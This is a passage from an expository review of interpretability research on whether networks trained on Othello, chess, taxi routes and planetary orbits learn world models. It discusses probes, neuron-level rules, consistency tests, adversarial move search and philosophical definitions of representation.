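Reading all 64 tiles correctly is a harder test than finding a few legal moves, which may partly explain the trend. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried looser tests, in which the probes had to get only 90% of the tiles right, or only the tiles that make each legal move playable, but the trend remained.

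As the board fills up near the end of the game, it becomes more likely that every empty tile is a legal move. When they all are, the network can predict the legal moves from the empty tiles, without computing who owns any disc. It has computed which tiles are empty after its first attention step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may combine this information with other simple features, such as whether the player to move surrounds a tile or whether the tile lies on the border.

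The network still uses the board late in the game, since the edits after move 30 changed its predictions almost as reliably as earlier ones. Nanda and colleagues therefore propose that it contains several circuits for predicting legal moves, one of which uses the full board. They also suggest that simple circuits might make an early guess, which later layers refine with the board. The two ideas are compatible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. It is also unclear why the probes become less accurate late in the game. The network may leave the board partly computed because it has shortcuts, or it may have learned the shortcuts because it has difficulty computing the full board.

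### Extracting rules automatically

Lin and colleagues found their rules partly by hand. Two of them, Karvonen and Can Rager, later helped write *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which trained a decision tree for each neuron on 6,000 games. Each tree predicted how active its neuron was by working through up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of each tile, the latest move and which discs that move had flipped. Every route through the tree that ended in high activity became a rule, and the neuron's full description was a list of these rules joined by "or". The three conditions that Nanda had found for neuron 1393 (C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is mine) together make one rule of this kind.

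In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). A method that could only add up separate facts about the board did worse, which suggests that the neurons respond to combinations of facts. The other 55% may also follow rules, including some that the trees can't express. For example, a line with four of the opponent's discs between the empty tile and the mover's disc has six conditions, too many for a tree with four questions.

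The study then replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons made its predictions much worse, especially when the neurons were in layers 5 and 6.

A finer test checked whether a neuron does what its tree describes. For each playable tile, the test used two three-tile patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one in a row or column. The study zeroed the neurons that the trees linked to one pattern (the target), then compared positions with only that pattern to positions with only the other (the control).

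| Effect on the move | All 60 tiles: target | All 60 tiles: control | 48 outer tiles: target | 48 outer tiles: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The abstract reports a 5- to 10-fold stronger effect on the target pattern. That matches the results for the outer tiles at the stricter thresholds, but the average drop in probability was only about twice as large as for the control. Even on the outer tiles, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of cases. The neurons do contribute to the predictions as the trees describe, but the network must have other ways of finding the same legal moves, as the multiple-circuits hypothesis predicts.

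### Features found without labels

Decision trees and probes can find only what researchers have thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation x from a long list of features h, only a few of which may be active at once. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and the second term penalises using many features.

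In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on their own Othello network. The autoencoders' features in the first layer mostly concerned corners and edges, while those in the second to fourth layers concentrated more on the centre, where discs flip often. Du and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders give a clearer and more robust picture than linear probes, which mainly find features that help with classification.

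The evidence for this is thin. Du and colleagues compared heat maps by eye, but one set shows how often each tile appears among an autoencoder's best features, and the other shows how many neurons have weights similar to a probe's. They did not edit the features to test whether the network uses them. Results also vary with the type of sparse autoencoder. *From States to Dynamics* compared eight types, and the F1 scores for reconstructing the board from their features ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

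Du and colleagues also report features for stability, mostly in the second to fourth layers. A disc is stable if no later move can flip it. They concede that these features varied between training runs and might reflect simpler facts about edges and corners. Their labels add to the doubt because, as described, they count an edge disc as stable if it lies next to a stable disc of either colour. A white disc beside a black corner disc can still flip if Black plays on its other side.

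### One network, several rule books

To test whether a network learns rules, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on equal mixes of two games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of an outflanked line. If Black outflanks three white discs, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. The rules differ only when a move outflanks three or more discs in a line, so many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

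The networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly in every game, and used nearly the same board representation for both games in a pair. Editing the board representation in one game with a probe vector trained on the other worked almost as well as using that game's own vector. In another experiment, the two games had the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so the same token stood for different tiles. The network still represented the board in nearly the same way for both games, up to a rotation. The probe vectors for the two games had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors rotated in the same way.

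When a list of moves fits both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the model's choice between the two sets of rules depends mostly on a short path that Chawla and colleagues traced. The neurons of the fourth layer write a signal on the tiles where the two games would give different boards, a single attention head in the fifth layer passes it on, and the neurons of that layer use it. The researchers then pushed this path towards one game or the other in positions that fitted both, and measured ordinary Othello's share of the probability on moves that were legal in only one game. The share rose from 0.48 to 0.68 in one direction and fell to 0.01 in the other, while the same edit to a different head had no effect.

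The network keeps one board and a separate signal for which rules apply, which is more organized than one would expect from a set of unrelated shortcuts. But the signal consists of tile-by-tile differences between two boards. It marks where the rules have different consequences and needn't describe either rule.

The network tracked the two boards less equally when ordinary Othello was mixed with DelFlank, a variant that deletes outflanked discs and lets players place a disc next to any of their own. Random DelFlank games soon become illegal in ordinary Othello, so the training data contained almost no lists longer than 12 moves that were legal in both games. On such lists, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network had come to follow the ordinary rules, and its representation of the DelFlank board had degraded. It therefore keeps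 track of both sets of rules only where doing so helped during training. Chawla and colleagues tested one size of network and only equal mixtures of two games, so this balance may differ in other settings.

### Detecting illegal moves

*From States to Dynamics* looked for signs of the game's rules, as well as board states, in Li and colleagues' network. It first had the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 contained only legal moves. At 58 moves per game, that is about one illegal move in 500.

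The study then replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones of three types: a move to an occupied tile, a move to an empty tile that outflanks nothing, and a move that would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activation after layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also identified the type of violation was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

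Moves to occupied tiles were the hardest type to identify. This is surprising because the network records which tiles are occupied after a single attention step. One possible reason is that the probe reads the activation at the move itself, when the tile is already occupied whether or not the move was legal.

The study also built a detector that trains on no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation z travels from one move to the next:

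d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.

It compares this distance with the usual distance at the same point in 2,000 legal games, then compares the four moves from t onwards with the four before. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter distances than legal ones. The detector scored 0.68, which is the chance that it rates a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one. Guessing would score 0.5. Measuring the distance between the features of the best sparse autoencoder raised the score to about 0.75. At the threshold the study chose, 37% of legal moves in a test set would still count as illegal.

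Even a probe that detected illegal moves perfectly might be detecting surprise rather than broken rules. The network was trained on random games, where every legal move is equally likely and illegal moves never occur, so the only surprising moves are illegal ones. The probe that distinguishes the three types of violation is better evidence that the activations encode broken rules, because surprise alone wouldn't reveal which rule a move broke. A network trained on human games could separate surprise from rule-breaking, since a terrible but legal move would be surprising. The study didn't try to push the activations towards an illegal move, so its results remain correlations.

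### Whether a patchwork counts as knowing the rules

A long list of local rules can still be an algorithm. One commenter on the LessWrong post compares Othello-GPT to a circuit that adds two numbers in parallel, where each part performs a simple logical operation and none looks like addition. A program that checks for legal moves also runs as a long series of local checks. On this view, the list is an algorithm if a short recipe could generate all of its rules. Another commenter argues that a transformer could hardly avoid using such rules, because a component that calculated flips exactly would need its own earlier results as input, and they aren't available in time.

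The evidence supports this view better for legal moves than for flips. The pattern neurons cover nearly every line that can make a move legal, so "one detector for each line" describes them well. For the neurons that compute the board, one rule is well documented, and the claim that many others resemble it is a conjecture. Nobody has shown that these rules cover the board as systematically.

The other reading is that "world model" overstates what Othello-GPT learned. The model seems to have learned flipping separately for each stretch of the board, with errors that later layers have to correct, whereas the term suggests something compact that applies one rule everywhere. Late in the game, the model can often predict legal moves without computing the full board. It also occasionally plays an illegal move, which a short program that applies the rules would never do.

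The two readings predict different patterns in those mistakes. If the network applies general rules with some noise, its errors should be spread fairly evenly over positions of similar difficulty. If it has learned each line separately, its errors should cluster on lines that were rare in training, even when it handles the same shape correctly elsewhere on the board. Lin and colleagues suggested examining the network's illegal moves to see whether they come from rare cases that its heuristics handle badly.

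## Behavioural tests of a consistent internal state

If a network's predictions come from one underlying state, such as a board or a position on a map, they should depend only on that state and not on the route that led to it. Researchers can test this without examining activations, by comparing the network's outputs with each other and with the rules to find mistakes.

### Two move orders, one board

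Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into two requirements. Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations (compression), and two that lead to different states should allow different ones (distinction). The paper assumes a world, such as Othello, with finitely many states and fixed rules for which moves are legal in each state and where each move leads.

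Suppose Black opens at F5 and White answers at D6. Black then plays C3 or C4, White plays D3, and Black takes whichever of C3 and C4 is left. The two move sequences are F5 D6 C3 D3 C4 and F5 D6 C4 D3 C3.

```
     after F5 D6 C3        after F5 D6 C4        both, after five moves

      B C D E F             B C D E F             B C D E F
   3  . B . . .          3  . . . . .          3  . B W . .
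   4  . . B B .          4  . B B B .          4  . B B B .
   5  . . W B B          5  . . W B B          5  . . W B B
   6  . . W . .          6  . . W . .          6  . . W . .
```

Both lists lead to the same board after five moves, and White's legal moves are B3, B5, F3, F4, G5 and G6. A network that allows B5 after one list but not the other fails the compression test.

After three moves the boards differ because Black has played C3 on one and C4 on the other. White can play D3, F3, F4 or G5 on either, but B3 only on the C4 board. A network that allows B3 after both move lists violates distinction. No single move is legal only on the C3 board, but the sequence D3 then C4 is, because C4 is already occupied on the other board.

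Accuracy on the next move can therefore hide serious errors. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability does not track the board at all, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

To score a network, they count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Take two different states q₁ and q₂, reached by the sequences s₁ and s₂. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and let B′ be the corresponding set for the network, the shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

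recall = share of B that the network accepts after s₁ and not after s₂,

precision = share of B′ that is legal from q₁ and not from q₂.

When two sequences lead to the same state, B is empty, so the pair scores 1 if B′ is also empty and 0 otherwise. The full sets are too large to compute, so the researchers estimate them from samples.

### Othello games and taxi routes

They applied the tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on random games and one on championship games, and to new networks trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route lists an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions on a map of 4,580 intersections. One network trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, one on the shortest routes after random delays were added to each street, and one on random walks. The first of these found the shortest path for 97%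 of new pairs of endpoints.

The first two scores for the Othello networks in the table come from Li and colleagues, who used nonlinear probes. The taxi probes are linear and predict the current intersection.

| Network | Legal next move | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
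| Othello, championship games | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network behind most of the Othello probing results passes these tests easily, so they support the probes in that case. The older measures rank the two Othello networks in the same order as the new tests but show a much smaller gap, although Vafa and colleagues say the older measures rate the two similarly. Probes and the new tests disagree most on the taxi networks, where a probe could read the current intersection more than 90% of the time from networks that scored 0.10 or less on compression.

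The compression score is very strict, however, because a pair fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations contains a direction that the network accepts after one sequence and rejects after the other. If continuations average 25 directions, each pair has 750 chances to fail, and a network that was inconsistent on one direction in 1,000 would pass only about 47% of the time. The random-walk network's 0.50 may therefore reflect rare inconsistencies. Its score also depends on the 1% threshold, and in a smaller run it rose from 0.16 with a 10% threshold to 0.79 with a 0.01% threshold.

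The threshold is also a problem for networks trained on human games. Karvonen's chess network estimated the players' skill from their moves and used the estimate to predict later moves. Two move orders that reach the same board may be typical of different kinds of player, so a good predictor could rightly give a poor but legal move a probability of 2% after one order and 0.5% after the other. The test would count this as an inconsistency about the rules. I suspect this partly explains the championship network's score of 0.00.

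### Detours

In a second experiment, the same group replaced some of a network's moves with randomly chosen legal ones while it generated a route or a game, then checked whether its later moves were still legal. This test doesn't depend on the threshold. The table gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid throughout.

| Moves replaced | None | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
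| Othello, championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with delays | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 41 tokens, so replacing 1% of moves should affect about a third of routes. About a third failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to break a route. In the MIT news item *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes the result as the effect of closing 1% of the streets, but the experiment changed 1% of the moves and left the map the same.

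The random-walk network handled detours well despite its middling compression score. Its share of valid routes fell to 0.74 only when the researchers replaced 75% of its moves. Random walks visit the unusual places that detours lead to, which shortest routes almost never reach, so a network trained only on shortest routes has few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk network's map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over others. When they corrupted true routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just isolated mistakes. But this comparison is visual, and they sampled the endpoints evenly from the whole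 map, which lowered the share of valid routes from over 95% to between 65% and 80%.

They also gave language models logic puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored 0.21 on compression. That is, it often judged the same new clue differently after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't describe current models.

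### What a network generalises by

Another way to test a network's internal state is to train it on a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) train an existing network further on a few examples of a small new task and see how it generalises from them. Many rules usually fit the examples, and the rules that a learner tends to settle on are its inductive bias. If a network has learned to track the Othello board, the new rules it learns should depend on the board. The researchers call their method an "inductive bias probe", although it does not read the network's activations.

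The Othello test gives every board a random label of 0 or 1, so two move lists that lead to the same board share a label. The network is trained on 100 labelled examples and its answers on new move lists are recorded, and this is repeated with 100 different sets of labels. One score measures how consistently move lists that lead to the same board get the same answer, and the other measures how consistently lists that lead to different boards get different answers. Both scores would be 0 for an uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one.

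A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving same boards the same answer and 0.62 for giving different boards different answers. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was more likely to give different boards the same answer if they had the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for the rest. The researchers also trained Othello networks with the Mamba architecture to output whole boards, and the wrong boards often still had the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the networks generalise by the legal next moves rather than the full board.

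I think this overstates what the Othello scores can show. The test positions all come from reorderings of a single set of opening moves, at most ten moves deep. The labels are random and unrelated to who owns which tile, so a network that stores the board tile by tile can't easily use its board to fit them. Its activations also carry the move order, which may be easier to fit.

Three other tasks in the same paper used sensible questions about the board, and prior training on the game improved the transformer's accuracy on all of them. Accuracy rose from 75% to 96% for judging which colour had more discs, from 86% to 97% for judging which half of the board held more black discs, and from 97% to nearly 100% for a question about the edges.

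Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better inductive-bias scores do better on these tasks, citing unsigned correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores gives the same values, but negative, so the networks with better scores were less accurate. One outlier, an untrained recurrent network, accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the figures still don't support the claim.

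The paper's evidence from astronomy is stronger. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor.

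For a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to describe the forces the network predicted. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

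This comparison has a weakness, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, which can't be inferred from positions alone. A planet is so light compared with its sun that its mass barely changes its orbit. But the researchers had scaled the forces in our solar system so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and those predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals the masses, and the search again found a wrong formula.

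Kepler predicted planetary positions from the shapes of orbits, decades before Newton explained those shapes by a force. The network seems to have got no further than Kepler did. It was trained only to predict positions, which doesn't require a representation of force.

The researchers also gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five simulated systems and a few of the forces, without telling them that these numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor, but the test was small.

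### Searching for the moves that break a chess network

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, search for a network's weak spots, which detours find only by chance. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million weights on six collections of games, using the same notation as Toshniwal and colleagues. An attacking program plays White against each network and makes only legal moves. It wins if the network's top choice for Black is an illegal move or a false claim that the game is over.

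On each turn, the strongest attack goes through every legal move a that White could make after the game so far, s. It looks up the probability that the network would give to each illegal reply b, and picks

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal b of M(b | s, a) ],

where M is the network's probability. White thus always steers towards the position where the network is most inclined to break the rules. The table gives results over 1,000 games per network, each starting from an opening in the training data. All four networks were trained in the ordinary way, to predict the next token. The attack percentages for human games follow from a comparison that the paper reports with different openings.

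| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games (%) | Random White moves win (%) | Strongest attack wins (%) | Attack on the board probe wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 88.6 |
| 2 million random | 99.1 | 85.4 | 99.9 | 77.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.9 | 67.3 | 97.2 | 54.1 |
| 16 million human | 99.9 | 10.7 | about 38 | about 6 |

The network trained on human games looks the safest, but mostly because the games stay close to its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with random legal moves, the strongest attack won 67% of them after 20 random moves and 86% after 60. Similarly, the championship Othello network played perfectly without detours but broke down after them.

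About half of the wins against the network trained on 10 million random games came from the network wrongly predicting that the game was over. These errors also break the rules, but they are weaker evidence than illegal moves about how the network tracks the board. Many networks also broke down in games longer than 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, which inflates the success of the weaker attacks. The strongest attack needed only about 50 moves on average against the 10-million-game network.

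Teaching networks the rules explicitly didn't solve the problem. Balogh and Jelasity trained some networks to predict all the legal moves at each point, with equal probability, instead of the one move in the record. A network trained this way on 10 million random games survived longer, about 81 moves on average, but still lost 99.2% of the time.

### The board probes in these networks

Balogh and Jelasity also fitted linear board probes to the last layer of every network, and found four signs that the decoded board has little to do with the network's moves:

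- An attack that picks White's moves to make the probe as wrong as possible usually did worse than random moves.
- Training a network and a probe together raised the probe's accuracy to almost 100% on the larger collections, but barely changed how often the attacks won.
- The changes to an activation that would most improve the probe were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the next move.
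- When the attack on the probe did force an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of these moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

They conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in most of the models. This seems to contradict Karvonen's finding that deleting pieces from the board representation of similar networks changed their moves to match.

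The difference in layers may explain most of the disagreement. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer and never edited the activations. In Othello, edits had no effect in the last layers although the board was still decodable there, probably because the network had already turned it into legal moves. A leftover copy of the board would produce all four signs, even in a network whose middle layers depend on the board. Training a probe on the last layer jointly with the network rewards the network for keeping a readable copy there, but not for using it.

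The fourth sign, moves that are illegal on the board the probe reads, shows that the network didn't choose those moves by correctly applying the rules to that board. Either it used a different, worse board, or it made a mistake in getting from the board to a move. The types of error give some support to the second explanation. In chess, a player in check must deal with the check, and a piece may be unable to move because that would expose its own king. Attempts to move a piece that was restricted in these ways were among the most common errors in every network. Working out which pieces can move takes further computation, which a network can get wrong even if its board is correct.

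### How far the two kinds of evidence conflict

A probe's accuracy is an average over typical positions, but an attack needs only one bad position to win. Suppose a network errs in 0.14% of positions, as the one trained on 10 million random games does, and White has 20 legal moves on each of 25 turns, so the attack examines 500 positions. Even if the errors fell at random, the attack would have about a 50% chance of finding one. It also steers towards errors, so a 97% win rate is compatible with a board that is nearly always right.

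A network can therefore have a decodable board that it uses on most inputs and still make an illegal move on a rare one. The patchwork of local rules described for Othello-GPT would produce both. The tests do conflict with the stronger claim, which people sometimes draw from probes, that the network has learned the rules and will apply them wherever they hold. The championship Othello network and the shortest-route taxi networks had good probe scores, yet a few unusual but legal moves made nearly all their games or routes go wrong. Errors this frequent show that what these networks learned holds only near their training data.

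The Othello network trained on random games, by contrast, passed all the 2024 tests, including those with detours on up to half its moves. But nobody has yet reported an attack on it as strong as the one on the chess networks, and chess networks trained on random games also looked sound until a program searched for their mistakes.

### People fail such tests too

One objection to these tests is that people would fail them too. Chess players sometimes make illegal moves, especially when short of time, and few could follow a 50-move game from the notation alone against an opponent who was trying to confuse them. A driver may know a city well and still not realise that two routes end at the same corner. We don't usually conclude that such people have no model of chess or of the city. Kepler's laws describe orbits without forces, so on their own they would also fail the force test.

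The reply is a good objection to the strictest scores. If one mistake in hundreds of moves counts as having no world model, people would fail the standard too, and a compression score of 0.50 or a successful attack after a long search is weak evidence of anything worse than occasional error. But none of these studies gave people the same tests, so the human failure rate is unknown.

The argument that people also make mistakes works much less well for the detours. A driver with even a rough map of Manhattan can recover from a wrong turn, but the network trained on shortest routes usually couldn't. People's mistakes at chess also tend to come from lapses of memory or attention. A player who forgets where a bishop stands can look at the board, and will usually accept that the move was illegal once someone points it out. The chess networks have no board to look at, so a fairer comparison would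 give them one or take it away from the players. Missing information doesn't explain the errors about planets, because that network already had every position it needed. A person who saw a few dozen of the true forces would probably notice that they grow as a planet approaches its sun, but most of the formulas fitted to the network's predictions leave out distance.

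## What a world model would have to be

Researchers mostly agree that a linear probe can read the Othello board from a network's activations, that editing this internal board changes the moves the network predicts, and that a few unusual moves cause networks that otherwise look sound to fail. They disagree about whether any of this amounts to a world model, partly because they use the term for claims of very different strength.

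### Four claims under one name

- The information is decodable: a simple probe can read it from the activations.
- The network uses the information: changing it inside the network changes the output to match.
- The information forms a state with dynamics: the network carries the state forward and updates it by rules, so it could also work out states that haven't occurred.
- The network understands what it represents.

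Each claim needs its own evidence, but writers often move from one to the next without adding any. In *Does AI Understand the World* (2023), Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, says the original study showed "convincingly" that Othello-GPT discovered the board and the rules for placing pieces. That study had tested whether the board could be decoded from the network and whether the network used it, but not how the network represents the rules. That representation later turned out to consist largely of detectors for particular lines. Ng then says he has "little doubt" that language models trained on human text also build world models. He concludes that they understand the world to some extent, while granting that no agreed test of understanding exists.

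Kenneth Li, who led the Othello study, was more careful. His essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* presents the result through a parable about a crow that announces the next moves of Othello games. Wu (2026) notes in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that Li explicitly declines to infer understanding or intelligence from the parable.

### A definition that excludes trivial cases

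Li later wrote a definition that experiments could check, together with two of his Othello co-authors. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with a world in some state w. An observation function α turns the state into the network's input, x = α(w). The early layers turn the input into an activation, z = f₁(x), and the later layers turn the activation into an output, y = f₂(z). The network contains a world model if a simple function g recovers a simplified description φ(w) of the world:

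g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

In Othello, w is the game in progress, α maps it to a list of moves, g is a linear probe, and φ(w) labels each tile mine, theirs or empty. The description φ must also be simple, which in practice often means people can follow it. Without these limits, one could call the output of any function of the activations a model.

So far this only says that the information is decodable. Three further conditions make the definition more demanding.

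A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function h of the input gives the same result, h(x) = g(f₁(x)). Suppose a system has n changing quantities and someone records one number from it at each moment. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that 2n + 1 consecutive readings are generally enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth distortion. A network trained on such readings may therefore appear to have discovered the hidden system when the input already contained it. In Othello, a linear function of the move list gives which tiles are occupied but not who owns each disc, so only ownership is learned in this sense.

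A world model is *emergent* if no simple function of the network's output gives it. Finding sentiment in the activations of a network trained to label the sentiment of a text would be no surprise, since the label is its output. Othello-GPT's model of the board meets the condition because the network outputs only scores for moves, and many different boards have the same legal moves.

A world model is *causal* if it predicts some aspect of the output. Here h picks out that aspect and φ₂ computes it from the model alone:

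h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)).

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so this world model is causal but incomplete. In Othello, the relevant aspect of the output is which moves are legal, φ₂ is the game's placement rule, and the board edits supply the evidence. The board is nearly complete for the network trained on random games, since Baldwin could overwrite the whole activation with one built from a board and still mostly get that board's legal moves.

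The definition also allows for a *local* world model, which holds only for some states of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. The championship Othello network seems to have a local world model, because its internal board representation supports nearly all its predictions near its training data but breaks after a few random moves.

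They leave out dynamics on purpose and treat perfect behaviour as insufficient. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a look-up table, and they see no point in calling that a model of the game. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) builds its formal definition on latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate the data, rather than on states that people can name.

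### Use, and the possibility of error

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use an analogy to explain why decoding information from a system isn't enough to show that the system represents it. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

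Mainstream philosophical theories of representation provide three criteria. An activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Probes provide evidence only about the first criterion. Edits provide evidence about the second if the output changes as the hypothesis predicts, and not merely because the edit damaged the network.

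The third criterion excludes the ripples, which can't be wrong about the letters. Othello-GPT can be wrong about the board, at least when it has been edited. One of Baldwin's edits flipped a second disc by accident, and the network's mistaken prediction matched the resulting board. A more natural case would be an unedited network that plays an illegal move because its decoded board is wrong in a way that would make the move legal. Such cases might be found among the illegal moves that Lin and colleagues suggested examining.

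Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment on language models by Belinda Li and colleagues that is closer to the Othello edits than the city edits are. The models had been further trained on descriptions of liquids in beakers. One text emptied the first beaker and another emptied the second. The researchers took the activations from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker's initial description with the ones from the second text. The result describes a world with both beakers empty and corresponds to no real text. The model's continuations fitted that world more often than with either set of activations alone, though not always.

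Millière and Buckner call the Othello results tentative evidence of a world model in a toy domain. Language models would acquire a world model from text only if the text contained enough information about the world and using that information helped them predict the next token. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence of world models in most existing language models, and that intervention experiments had not yet been done on the most capable ones.

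### Maps, orreries and ants

Mitchell's criteria for a world model go beyond whether the system uses it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she concludes from several definitions that a world model should be causal, compressed, relevant to the system's tasks and "algorithmically efficient", meaning that the system can use it without too much work. She also describes Jacob Andreas's scale, which orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table covers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can also show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier.

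Mitchell puts the geography in word vectors at the level of maps. The Othello board is harder to classify. A researcher can find the position after a hypothetical move by adding the move to the list and decoding the new board, which resembles turning the handle of an orrery. But this works because the network processes a new list, so it doesn't show that the network runs the game forward by itself.

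*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes how Melanie Mitchell changed her mind about Othello-GPT. The original nonlinear probes didn't impress her, because they might have worked out the board themselves. The linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" did, especially after she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She accepts that the board representation is causal and relevant to the task, but doesn't think anyone has shown that it is abstract or efficient. If the network has only a patchwork of local rules, she would compare it with Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' motion. Such a network couldn't adapt to a 10×10 board, for example.

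The 10×10 test isn't quite fair, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra tiles and would need more training before it could play. A better test would compare how many games it and a new network need to learn the larger board. Chawla and colleagues found that one board representation served two sets of rules, which is some evidence of abstraction. Mitchell's criticism applies better to the way the network computes flips than to its representation of the board.

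Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines a world model as a system's lasting, stable internal record of the things in some part of the world. The system can update this record and ideally keeps it current. His example is an ant that adds up its own movements as it wanders, so it always has a record of where it is and can walk straight home. If someone altered that record, the ant would presumably walk to the wrong place.

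Othello-GPT instead computes a new board at every move, and an edited board lasts for one prediction unless researchers also rewrite the history. By Marcus's standard, the board is up to date but not persistent. This isn't obviously a defect, because the network's input always includes the complete list of moves. Quanta Magazine recounts that the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on world models in the 1980s, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Likewise, Othello-GPT can recompute the board from the moves, so it has little need to store it. Persistence would matter in a task where the early moves dropped out of the input.

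Later in 2025, Marcus claimed in *LLMs are not like you and me* that language models never induce proper world models, and that this is why they can't play chess reliably. But a system that plays unreliably could have either no world model or a patchy one. Karvonen's chess network, though not a general language model, occasionally made illegal moves and still used an internal board representation that could be decoded. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* argues that people don't have clean world models either, only messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well.

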